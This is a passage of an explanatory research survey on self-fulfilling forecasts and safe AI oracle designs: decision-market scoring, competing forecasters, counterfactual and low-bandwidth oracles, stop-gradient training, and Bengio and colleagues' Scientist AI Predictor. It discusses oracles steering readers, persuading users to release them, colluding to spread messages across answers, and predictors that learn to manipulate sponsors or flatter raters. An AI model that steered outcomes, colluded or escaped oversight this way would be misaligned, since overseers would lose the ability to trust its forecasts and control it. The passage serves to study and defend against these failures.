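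Chen and colleagues also prove that every action must have some chance of being chosen. If the authority would never choose leaflets, two forecasters who disagree only about leaflets would expect the same payment for any given report, so no payment rule could make both strictly prefer to tell the truth. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that forecasters do not need to know how the decision maker chooses, as long as they trust that any action could be chosen.

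The drawback is that the authority sometimes has to choose the worse campaign. With a 10% chance of leaflets, its overall chance of success falls from 50% to 47.5%. Reducing the chance of leaflets to 1% raises this to 49.75%, but the authority then has to multiply the score by 100 whenever it chooses leaflets. In a market, the sponsor's largest possible loss grows without limit as the chance of choosing the worse option shrinks. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) also points out that the experts' rewards become highly variable, and proposes using other experts' forecasts in place of the outcomes that nobody observes.

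Random choice is unsuitable when an action could be disastrous. Few officials would let an epidemic spread because a random draw selected that option, and forecasters who expect officials to ignore the draw have no reason to forecast the option's results honestly.

### Paying for good results

A sponsor who can measure how good an outcome is can choose the best action every time. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that paying the forecaster in proportion to the sponsor's benefit gives the forecaster a reason to recommend the best action. This payment alone does not ensure accurate probabilities, because any forecast that leads to the right choice earns the same amount.

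Boeken and colleagues add a small bonus for accuracy. For example, the authority could pay 1 if the campaign succeeds, plus 0.2 × (1 − squared error). An honest forecaster expects 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65, while one who lies to get the leaflets chosen expects 0.25 + 0.1625 = 0.4125. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference in value between any two actions, so whoever sets it needs to know roughly how large that difference is.

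This method gives no strict incentive to be accurate about the rejected option. It also requires a measure of everything the sponsor cares about. Hudson (2024) objects in *Joint Scoring Rules* that such a measure is often hard to specify, and that the method can fail if an outcome changes what the sponsor wants or stops them from reporting honestly.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's alternative is to pay two or more forecasters based on their relative scores. Each receives their own score for the chosen action minus the average score of the others, so the payments always add up to zero. If an action makes the outcome easier or harder to predict, everyone's score rises or falls by the same amount, so nobody gains.

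The sponsor also needs a way to handle disagreement between forecasters. In Hudson's main result, the sponsor believes the most favourable forecast for each action and then chooses the action that looks best. The table shows what happens with the two vaccine campaigns if two forecasters both give the leaflets their true chance of 0.25.

| First forecast for clinics | Second forecast for clinics | Authority chooses | First forecaster's expected score | Second forecaster's expected score |
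|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Clinics | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Clinics | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Leaflets | 0 | 0 |

A forecaster who lies alone doesn't change the decision and loses 0.09. If both lie, the authority chooses the leaflets, but either forecaster could gain 0.09 by telling the truth about the clinics. Exaggerating doesn't help either. A forecaster who gives the leaflets a 90% chance gets the authority to choose them, but loses about 0.42 to an honest rival.

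Hudson proves that in every Nash equilibrium, where no forecaster gains by deviating alone, the sponsor takes the best action and all forecasters report its true probabilities. The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities for every action. Hudson also argues that no other kind of scoring rule can achieve this if it treats all outcomes, actions and forecasters alike. Ordinary scoring is therefore unlikely to produce honest forecasts by accident.

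Forecasts for rejected actions can still be wrong, but competition limits the errors. Suppose the leaflets really had a 40% chance and one forecaster announced 20%. A rival could announce slightly more than 50%, which would lead the authority to choose the leaflets, and the rival would win by about 0.03. With these numbers, a rival could beat any forecast for the leaflets below 30% in the same way, so no such forecast could last.

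Sponsors who don't want to ignore the less favourable forecast can average the two. This works if their preferences obey a standard consistency condition, which anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies. With three or more forecasters, one honest forecaster may be unable to move the average far enough, so the result holds only if groups of forecasters can change their reports together. A sponsor who wants honest forecasts for several actions can also choose among the actions at random. Unlike in a decision market with one forecast at a time, the sponsor can exclude any action that would be too harmful from the random choice.

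A forecaster can influence the outcome when the options are vague. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to visit without specifying the meal. If the forecaster predicts a disappointing meal, the professor orders something cheap and the prediction comes true. The professor could instead list every possible meal as a separate option. The list would be very long, but the professor can divide it in half, compare the halves, and repeat with the better half, so a thousand options require about ten comparisons.

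### Unequal knowledge and collusion

The main weakness of Hudson's theorem is its assumption that the experts share the same knowledge. Suppose one expert knows that the clinics have a 70% chance of success and the leaflets 60%, while a rival believes the chances are 50% and 30%.

If the expert is honest, the authority chooses the clinics and the expert beats the rival by (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04. If the expert instead announces 40% for the clinics and 60% for the leaflets, the most favourable forecasts are 50% for the clinics and 60% for the leaflets. The authority then chooses the leaflets, and the expert wins by (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.09. Like the expert in the hiring market, this expert benefits from steering the decision towards the option that others are most wrong about.

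Hudson is less worried about this if the forecasters are two parts of the same AI model, because they would have the same information. But two identical copies may each predict that the other will give the same report. A copy that treats its own report as evidence about the other's, as evidential decision theorists recommend, would expect a score of zero whatever it said, so it would have no reason to be honest.

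Forecasters who collude cannot increase their total payment, which is always zero, but they may not lose anything either. If both announce 20% for the clinics, each scores zero, just as they would if both were honest. A small bribe to each from a printing company would then make collusion attractive. Either could gain 0.09 by breaking the agreement, so they would have to trust each other or be able to punish cheating.

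### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated sponsor was more likely to choose actions with a higher predicted value. Hudson deliberately trained the forecasting model in a way that let it improve its score by changing the sponsor's choice.

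Without competition, the model became the most accurate about the actions the sponsor chose. Its accuracy across all actions rose, then fell sharply, because it learned to give false forecasts that kept the sponsor away from unpredictable actions. The sponsor's results stopped improving at about the same time. With competition, both kinds of accuracy rose and the sponsor's results kept improving.

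In another experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to manipulate the sponsor. Making it compete with an exact copy of itself had almost the same effect as training it where its forecasts could not influence the choice. The theory predicts this, because the effect of the choice cancels out completely when both make the same forecast. Competition between two slightly different versions of the model reduced manipulation faster and further. Hudson suspects this was because the sponsor tried a wider range of actions.

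The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule and the way the sponsor combined forecasts. They show that competition can remove an incentive built into the experiment, but not whether it would work with people, real data, or models that have very different information.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Some designs for oracle AI disconnect the oracle's reward from the reader's reaction. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that an oracle wants to escape human control and could write at least one answer that would persuade its users to release it. The paper's *counterfactual oracle* has nothing to gain from writing that answer.

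Suppose the users want to know a company's profit in three months. One episode works like this:

1. The oracle writes its answer without knowing whether anyone will read it.
2. A random device hides the answer with a small probability, for example 1%. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do the users read the answer.
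4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits three months, compares the answer with the actual profit and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.

The oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer, which happens with probability 0.01, and otherwise its reward is zero. An unread answer cannot affect the profit, so ordinary proper scoring works again. The best answer is the expected profit *given that nobody reads the answer*. Persuading the users to do something brings no reward, because the oracle's episode has ended by the time they read its answer.

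The method is similar to choosing at random in a decision market. The question covers only one response, which is to ignore the oracle, and the method makes sure that this response sometimes happens.

The oracle must be unable to tamper with the automatic system, and the system must be able to check the answer. For example, an oracle's opinion on whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. Users must also not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle would then predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

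### When the unread world is the wrong one

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a small neural network on 26 fictional companies with profits from 0 to 25. If people read the forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody read its forecasts, but its forecasts remained wrong when people read them.

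For example, a company that would make a profit of 6 without a forecast makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 after the oracle announces 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have been correct once published, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. More training cannot correct this error, because the oracle already gives the best answer to the question it is asked.

Heitzig has a basic objection to counterfactual questions, which some researchers have proposed for non-agentic AI. People who ask an oracle something intend to read the answer, so they already know the assumption "nobody reads this" is false. If their beliefs affect the outcome, the answer describes the wrong world. Heitzig would rather ask what will happen after someone reads the answer, and let the oracle report a set of probabilities when several would be correct.

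But sometimes people do want to know what would happen without the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks an oracle about future risks wants predictions that people can then stop from coming true. Officials deciding whether to act against an epidemic need to know how bad it would be if they did nothing. "Many cases" is a useful answer to them even if their response prevents those cases, but it is much less useful to a hospital manager who has to prepare for what happens after the officials respond.

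Learning only from unread episodes is also slow. If 1% of answers were erased, the oracle would need about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. Erasing more would speed up learning but withhold more answers from users, and one of those could be an urgent warning. Users might also react to a missing answer. If a bank's depositors expected a forecast every morning, its absence might alarm them.

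*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning. The oracle works out which answer would be most accurate if nobody read it. Users can therefore read every answer, instead of losing some to erasure, but the designers have to rely on the model's predictions about a situation they never observe.

### A short list of permitted answers

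Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can only select one answer from a list that its designers have written and believe to be safe. In the most extreme case, the only answers are "yes" and "no", which leaves no room for a persuasive message.

The users always read the answer, and the oracle's reward depends on what happens next. For example, the oracle might pick which of ten companies' shares will do best in the next week. Its reward would be 1 if that company came first, 7/9 if third and 0 if last. If the users cannot easily tell whether an answer was good, they can compare it with a random alternative. A foundation could fund both the research project that the oracle recommends and another chosen at random, and reward the oracle for the difference between their results.

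A short list of possible answers prevents complicated manipulation, but the oracle can still steer events by choosing among them. If investors buy whichever shares the oracle names, it can make almost any answer on the list come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after the oracle gives it.

The oracle must also maximize only its reward for the present question. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking answers. Two oracles could do the same together. If each can send 5 bits, each has 32 possible answers, but together they can send 1,024 combinations, which may not all be safe even if all 32 answers are. To prevent this collusion, users have to check and reward the first oracle's answer before they consult the second.

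| Method | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecast | A list of responses that accounts for all of the forecast's influence | People react in ways the list leaves out, or the forecaster gains by lying about an option that nobody will choose |
| Random choice with adjusted scores | A known chance, above zero, of every action | An action is too harmful to risk, or the sponsor cannot afford the largest payments |
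| Payment for good results | A measure of how good each outcome is | The measure leaves out something the sponsor cares about |
| Competing forecasters | At least two forecasters with the same knowledge, who affect events only through the sponsor's choice | One knows more than another, or they have an outside interest in the result and can keep an agreement |
| Counterfactual oracle | Occasional unread answers, and an automatic check that the oracle cannot influence | Users need to know what will happen after they read the answer |
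| Short list of answers | Answers that are safe alone and in combination, and a separate reward for each question | Giving an answer makes that answer come true |

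## Training a predictor that is not selected for its effects on the world

The same scoring rule can give a forecaster very different incentives, depending on how a developer applies it. If the developer fits the model to outcomes that have already happened, the model cannot gain by changing them. But if the developer releases several models and keeps whichever scores best, a model that makes events easier to predict has an advantage, even if nobody meant to reward that.

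### A fixed archive of past data

If developers train the bridge forecaster only on records of old appeals, its forecasts during training can't change those records, so trying to influence donors wouldn't improve its score. Treutlein and Hudson suggest in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that a system trained this way may learn a good model of the world and learn to match its forecasts to that model, without learning to choose forecasts for their effects.

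The archive may contain earlier forecasts and people's reactions to them, from which the model can learn how readers behave. The model could use this knowledge to steer readers, but training on the archive doesn't reward it for doing so. The training also doesn't determine what the model will do once people read its forecasts. It might predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast, or it might search for a forecast that stays correct after publication.

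### Learning from outcomes that the forecast affected

Now suppose the forecaster keeps learning after its release. It announces p, receives the outcome of the appeal, and adjusts. Developers usually make such adjustments by gradient descent, which calculates how a slight change in the forecast would change the error, then moves the forecast in the direction that reduces the error.

If the outcome is y (1 for success, 0 for failure), the squared error of a forecast p is (p − y)², and its slope with respect to p is 2(p − y). This calculation treats y as fixed, although a different forecast might have led to a different outcome. Averaged over many appeals with forecast p, the slope is 2(p − f(p)), where f(p) is the probability of success when the forecast is p. The average slope is zero only at a fixed point, where f(p) = p.

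Someone who knew f could instead take the slope of the whole expected error, including the forecast's effect on the outcome:

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The added term, f′(p)(1 − 2p), is the reward for steering. A *stop-gradient* treats a quantity as a constant when calculating a slope. Applying it to f(p) removes the steering term. The table shows how strongly each term pushes the bridge forecast up (positive) or down (negative) when f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

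| Announced probability | Push from accuracy | Push from steering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 1.0 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

With the stop-gradient, only the accuracy column matters, and the forecast settles at 0.6. Without it, the forecast rises all the way to 1.

Treutlein and Hudson also describe this as a game between two parts of an oracle. One part chooses the forecast that best matches the oracle's beliefs, and the other updates those beliefs to account for the forecast. The game is in equilibrium only at a fixed point. With small enough steps, training converges to a nearby fixed point if the slope of f there is below 1. In the bank run example, it would therefore end at 0.1 or 0.9, depending on where it started. Oesterheld and colleagues think this kind of training could be safer than maximising the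 score, because the forecasts are honest and nothing selects the fixed point to serve a goal. Training could still, by chance, start at a point that leads to the forecast that ruins the bank.

Ordinary training on observed outcomes has this protection automatically, because it treats the outcome as a fixed number. Other algorithms, such as policy-gradient methods and Q-learning, lack it. A policy-gradient method varies the forecaster's announcements at random and then makes the ones with good scores more likely. In the bridge example, announcements near 1 get better scores, so the forecast drifts towards 1. Q-learning also ends at 1, because it estimates the average score of every possible announcement and picks the announcement with the highest. A developer could switch to either method for technical reasons and start rewarding influence without changing the scoring rule.

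Dividing influence among many forecasters also weakens the reward for steering. Treutlein and Hudson model a prediction market whose published forecast is a weighted average of the traders' forecasts. If a hundred equally weighted traders forecast the bridge appeal and are scored by squared error, each has so little effect on the average that the market settles at about 0.601, very close to the fixed point.

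### Choosing among versions after release

Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the most accurate. Suppose version A always forecasts a 0.6 chance that a bridge appeal will succeed, and version B always forecasts 1. If each version serves its own towns, B's forecasts raise its towns' chances of success enough to give it the lower expected error, so the developers keep B. If they score both versions on the towns that read A's forecasts, B loses that advantage and they keep A. Scoring competing versions on the same outcomes prevents either from gaining an advantage through the outcomes its own forecasts would have caused.

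Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested what can happen when an algorithm is selected for its effects on the world. They use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change that an algorithm's behaviour causes in its own data. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and prevents the crashes it predicts. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to cause such a shift *hidden* if the learning algorithm would not respond to it even with unlimited training, and *revealed* if it would.

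In one of two very simple tests, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is 0. But if its forecast for one number is above 0.5, the other number will be exactly 0 in the next round. A model that forecasts just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to its expected squared error now in order to make the other number easier to predict in the next round.

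The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a model plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next. Krueger and colleagues set the model to maximise only its present reward, so they wanted it to defect every time.

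Ordinary training almost always gave the intended behaviour in both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains a group of models side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Models trained this way often exploited their influence on later rounds, especially in large groups with frequent replacement.

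This happened even when replacement followed every round, so looking further ahead does not fully explain it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also responds to a correlation between a model's choices in successive rounds. A model that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, so it is receiving the higher reward when the algorithm decides which models to copy.

Q-learning sometimes failed the prisoner's dilemma test without any selection among models. In three of five runs, the model kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it cooperated mostly right after cooperating, with a reward of 0, and defected mostly right after defecting, with a reward of −0.5. Its estimates for the two moves could therefore stay almost equal, even though defecting always gave a higher immediate reward.

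Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves each model to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another model benefits from its cooperation. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to its level under ordinary training. The main exception was a group of ten models with replacement after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

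The remedy did not work well in a more complicated simulation of a news site. There, showing an article to a reader increased that reader's interest in the topic, and kinds of readers who disliked what they saw visited less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but the readers' interests also changed faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single kind of reader within a few hundred steps. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change above 60% accuracy and less below it. The researchers suggest that only fairly good predictors can find and use this kind of influence.

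These results are good evidence that a new layer of selection can change what a model learns while the loss function stays the same. They don't show how strongly real readers react, because Krueger and colleagues built the influence into all of these environments.

### Reward from users

Many developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Bengio and colleagues point out that this explicitly rewards an answer for its effect on the people who evaluate it. One known result is sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Krueger and colleagues note that a model could also improve its ratings by making people's preferences easier to satisfy.

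The timing of users' ratings also matters. Users who rate a forecast immediately can reward flattery, but they cannot reward the forecast for what happens later. If they wait to see whether the forecast comes true, they may give full credit to one that made itself come true.

### Finding a self-fulfilling answer by reasoning

A predictor might arrive at self-fulfilling answers just by reasoning well, even if it is never rewarded for them. Abram Demski explored this worry in a story about a machine called Predict-O-Matic. If such a machine knows that townspeople will read its forecast of the bridge appeal, it can simulate the repeated retraining and reach 0.6 before anyone reads the forecast.

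Preventing the predictor from modelling itself may not be enough. Suppose its model of the world implies that another system's forecasts always come true and that an important person will act on the next one. Any consistent prediction of the future must then include a forecast from that system that is still correct after the person acts on it.

The essay *Predictors as Agents* imagines a powerful system that predicts what a camera in an AI laboratory will record, while the researchers consult its predictions. Two colleagues, Alice and Bob, suspect each other of plotting. If the system predicts that Alice will denounce Bob, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her and she supports him. Either prediction would come true, and the essay argues that the system would give whichever one led to the more predictable future.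 In an extreme case, it might find a speech that made everyone who heard it behave in a very predictable way.

The essay now opens with an update that withdraws this argument. Suppose the system predicts a quarrel 70% of the time and peace 30% of the time, and each prediction comes true. Its training data then contain 70% quarrels and 30% peace, matching its predictions. If peace is easier to predict in detail, the system will get better at predicting those details, but this does not push it to predict peace more often. According to the update, such a model will probably be biased toward self-fulfilling answers that are simpler to learn, but this bias does not come from searching for a better score.

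So a model that can find self-fulfilling answers does not necessarily give the ones that score best. This argument applies to a model that developers fit to observed outcomes. If they instead used a policy gradient, or kept whichever version scored best after release, predictions of peace would become more common.

A preference could also come from how the model searches for an answer. Suppose one self-fulfilling forecast would leave ten equally likely futures and another would leave only one. A model that considers both forecasts equally likely and reports the single most probable combination of forecast and future will choose the second forecast. Its answers would make the world more predictable even though nobody rewarded it for doing so.

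### Could a goal arise without a reward?

Training that never rewards influence may still produce a model that pursues it. On a fixed archive, a model that describes the world and a model with a goal of being accurate can give identical answers and so get the same score. They might act differently only after release, when the model with the goal could make the world easier to predict. Treutlein and Hudson warn that training may set the right incentives on the training examples and still produce a model that pursues a different objective elsewhere.

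Bengio and colleagues discuss two versions of this worry. One is that any capable system with a lasting goal, even predicting well, will tend to seek its own survival and more resources. The other is that training may by chance produce an *inner optimiser*, a part of the network that searches for ways to achieve its own goal. They also think models trained to imitate human writing may pick up human drives from it. They aim to remove the reward for influence and then to show that a dangerous predictor is unlikely to appear by accident.

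### The Scientist AI Predictor

Bengio and colleagues call their design Scientist AI. Its central part, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data. Its target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that results from updating a broad set of initial beliefs on those data. The Predictor is supposed to be "disinterested", meaning that the effects of its predictions should not influence what it predicts.

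To keep the Predictor from copying people's goals, the developers would first label the data. They would label a measurement or a proof as a fact, but most text as a record that someone made a claim. If a company's website says that its product is safe, the Predictor learns that the company wrote this, and treats the product's safety as a separate question. Bengio and colleagues state what this labelling has to achieve but do not give a finished method.

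Training must also be *consequence-invariant*. No part of it may reward, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause, or would be expected to cause, after release. This rules out both reinforcement learning on real-world results and choosing between saved versions of the model by their accuracy after release. Developers may use records of what happened after the Predictor gave an answer only as ordinary data for a new training run. That data could still reflect changes the old Predictor caused, as in repeated retraining, but the new run would not favour a model for causing them.

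The Predictor must still model its own influence. It learns to estimate, for example, how likely a bank run is if the system announces 10%, and it treats the announcement as an intervention, not as evidence about the bank. During training, no learning signal may pass back through the announced value. This restriction has the same purpose as a stop-gradient. Separate software then selects what to publish, using rules that people can inspect.

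Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. Their definition involves exchanging future events that are equally probable under the initial beliefs, while leaving the past unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and the counterpart produced by such an exchange alike.

One of their examples is a marker that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time, with chances that depend partly on the published predictions. Left and right are mirror images here. A training process that favoured Predictors for drawing the marker to +10 would break the rule by treating them differently from Predictors that draw it to −10. The rule does not exclude a Predictor that always draws the marker back to 0, because that Predictor is its own mirror image.

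The rule applies to training, not to every Predictor that training produces. Bengio and colleagues accept that an imperfect Predictor will usually make lopsided errors, and such errors could by chance move the marker to +10. They therefore need a separate argument that harmful accidents are rare.

### A bound on the share of dangerous predictors

The argument starts with a particular harm that the designers want to prevent, such as the system escaping human oversight. Before an answer is released, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the odds of that harm compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the guardrail withholds the answer. A *dangerous* Predictor is one that would still raise the odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit over the whole period of use, even with the guardrail. Because the guardrail relies on the Predictor's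 own estimates, a dangerous Predictor is usually one that repeatedly underestimates the risk of harm.

Next, the argument groups all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the Bayesian posterior. At any point in training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. After training, the share in every band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands, which is the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor, is also at most C × R. For example, if in each band at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous at the start, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, that chance is at most one in a million.

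The bound is therefore only as good as the reasons for thinking R and C are small. For R, Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrong safety judgments per user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

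Bengio and colleagues stress that this number is only an illustration and that their theorem does not assume independence. But the number is so small because it treats the errors as independent. If a single fault made a Predictor underestimate every slow psychological harm, all 10,000 errors would occur together, and the share could be close to one in a hundred. An inner optimiser would likewise be a common cause of errors. In the paper's appendix, Bengio and colleagues similarly note that dangerous Predictors might not be rare if the relevant errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

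The argument about C is that training has no signal that selects for dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something training does respond to, such as fit to the data. Researchers could look for such a correlation by checking whether gradients or other quantities visible during training predict which of several equally accurate models are dangerous. The lack of a direct signal is the strongest reason to make training consequence-invariant, because a large C would be unsurprising if training rewarded real-world effects.

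Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Bengio and colleagues propose training many models from different random starts and looking for dangerous ones within narrow ranges of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the search could not prove that claim.

### What else the safety case needs

A small C × R is not enough to make a system safe. The exact Bayesian posterior must also be safe when used behind the guardrail, which Bengio and colleagues treat as a further assumption. Many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together add too much. The initial beliefs and the data must also be neutral, because someone could choose them so that even the exact posterior leads to harm.

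The definition of danger uses the Bayesian posterior's estimate of risk instead of the true risk. If the data contain no evidence of a hazard, a Predictor can count as safe under this definition and still contribute to a disaster. Bengio and colleagues exclude mistakes of this kind from their guarantee, along with deliberate misuse, questions designed to mislead the system, agents that other people build on top of the Predictor, and interactions between several Predictors. They also say they have only partly solved the problem of extracting information from a model, because a network may contain information that never appears in its verbal output.

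Bengio and colleagues say that the formal rule is also hard to confirm from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the plain requirement of never rewarding consequences is an open question. Developers can check the plain requirement more directly by looking at which data and scores they use to adjust the model and choose between versions. This check would reveal an explicit reward for influence, but not a goal that arose without one.

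## Choosing one answer when several would be self-consistent

Several answers can be correct even when the predictor gains nothing from its effects on the world. In an example from Heitzig, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and it will affect how hard everyone works and how much money they put in. If the oracle announces 10%, 80% or 90%, the chance of success will match the number it announced.

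Heitzig uses this reaction function:

g(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1)

The function's slope is about 0.49 at 10%, 1.17 at 80% and 0.79 at 90%, so small errors grow near 80% and shrink near 10% and 90%. If the oracle gives no answer, the chance of success is 40%.

The effects of choices like this can accumulate. In Bengio and colleagues' example, a marker moves left or right at each step, and whatever chance of a step to the right an oracle announces becomes the actual chance, if it is between 25% and 75%. An oracle that always announces 75% and one that always announces 25% would both be perfectly calibrated, but after 100 steps the first will have moved the marker about 50 places to the right and the second about 50 places to the left.

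As with the bank run, the designers need some way to choose other than scoring the oracle for accuracy, because 10% and 90% have the same expected squared error.

### The main options

One option is to announce the figure people would reach on their own. Suppose the founder and her investors start from 40%, work out how they would react to that figure, then how they would react to the result, and so on, getting 31%, 23%, 17% and eventually 10%. The argument for announcing 10% is that the oracle only saves them the work. But few people reason this way, so in practice the announcement would cut the startup's chance from 40% to 10%.

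The oracle could instead announce the fixed point that its users like best, as FixDT chooses the one with the highest expected utility. People who ask for a forecast presumably have some claim to decide how it affects them. The founder would choose 90%, but a competitor who asked the same question would choose 10%. Investors who knew that the founder had picked the number might also take it less seriously, and then the 90% forecast might no longer be accurate.

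Abstaining avoids the choice and leaves the startup's chance at 40%. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using an oracle only when there is a single, desirable fixed point, which would mean abstaining here. The founder would then learn nothing, and investors might take the refusal as a bad sign. Bengio and colleagues point out that withholding an answer is cautious only if doing nothing is safe, which it may not be when people are waiting for a warning.

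The two remaining options are to pick the fixed point with the least predicted harm or to report a set of probabilities instead of one number.

### Criteria written in advance

In Bengio and colleagues' design, the Predictor does not make this choice. It estimates what would happen after each possible announcement, and each of these questions has one answer. The choice belongs to the scaffold, the code around the Predictor that decides what to publish. The scaffold looks for a number q that satisfies

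q = Q(success | do(announce q)),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate. If several numbers do, the scaffold has to choose between them by explicit criteria that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues accept criteria such as calibration on fixed data, how closely a number satisfies the equation, or a lower predicted probability of some harm that the designers have specified.

For the founder, 10% and 90% both satisfy the equation exactly, so the choice will probably depend on the harm criterion. If the harm is that the startup fails, the scaffold should announce 90%. The guardrail, which compares each answer with giving no answer, would also count against 10%. Without an answer, the odds of failure are 1.5 to 1, and announcing 10% raises them to 9 to 1.

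A different definition of harm can reverse this. Suppose investors would put in $1 million after a forecast of 10% and $20 million after a forecast of 90%, and the designers want to prevent losses of more than $10 million. The scaffold should then announce 10%, because investors would have too little at stake to lose that much, whereas announcing 90% would create a 10% risk of such a loss. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm to the designers and say that choosing one is a very difficult normative question. They add that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

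They also accept that choosing the safer forecast is a form of agency. They aim to keep that agency in code that people can inspect and out of the Predictor, whose training is consequence-invariant.

If no fixed point exists, the scaffold can publish a number that comes close to satisfying the equation, but this choice can also affect the outcome. In the election where a candidate gets 46% of the vote after a poll that shows 50% or more, and 52% after a lower one, announcing 50% would be wrong by 4 points and announcing 49.9% by only 2.1. A scaffold that minimises the error would therefore announce 49.9%, and the candidate would win, even though the scaffold chose the number only for its accuracy.

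### Answering with a set

Heitzig objects to letting the system choose at all, because a capable system could learn to use any discretion to get outcomes it prefers. People consult an oracle because they want to act on what they learn, so he wants to keep the oracle's influence but remove its choice of answer. His oracle reports a *credal set*, a set of probabilities instead of a single number, and a fixed rule determines which set.

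It is too weak to require only that the set include the chance of success once people have read the set. The set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both pass. They have no value in common, so no set that passes is contained in all the others, and the oracle would still have to choose. The range from 0% to 100% also always passes, although it is useless.

Heitzig's stronger requirement takes into account that readers may narrow an answer down. Someone who hears "10% to 40%" might act as if the oracle had announced 40%. Let C be the oracle's answer, let C′ be any part of it, and let f(C′) be the chance of success if people act on C′. The answer has to satisfy

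C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

This means C contains exactly the results that the different ways of narrowing it down would produce, so no reading of the answer can make it false. The empty set is a subset of C and represents a refusal to answer, so every valid answer includes the 40% chance that follows a refusal.

Several sets may still meet this requirement, so the oracle reports the smallest. Adding values to a set gives readers more ways to narrow it down, which can add possible results but never remove any. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a process with this property has a smallest set that reproduces itself. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, it does not require people's reactions to be continuous.

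### Working out the founder's answer

To apply the rule, the oracle needs to know how people react to sets as well as to single numbers. Heitzig assumes that the founder acts on the middle of the range, m, but that vagueness unsettles her and pulls the result back towards 40%. If the range has width w, then

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

The calculation starts with an empty set. In each round, the oracle works out the result of every way of narrowing down the current set and adds the results to the set.

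| Round | What people act on | Resulting chance, added to the set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No answer | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 31% |
| 3 | 31% | 23% |
| 3 | 31% and 40% | 27% |

Further rounds add values closer and closer to 10%. On a fine grid, Heitzig finds that the smallest set contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus isolated points such as 27%, 31% and 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90%. The process starts at 40%, below the unstable fixed point at 80%, so it can only move down towards 10%.

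Heitzig also defines an "even-handed" version, which is the smallest valid set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent number. For the founder, this is the whole range from 10% to 90%.

A range with scattered extra points is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers allowing only intervals. The result is especially simple if higher announcements never lower the chance of success and if announcing a range never leads to a result outside those that its individual values would produce (the *no-overshoot condition*). The answer then runs from the baseline to the fixed point that people would reach from there, which for the founder is 10% to 40%. The oracle can find this interval by repeatedly applying g to one number.

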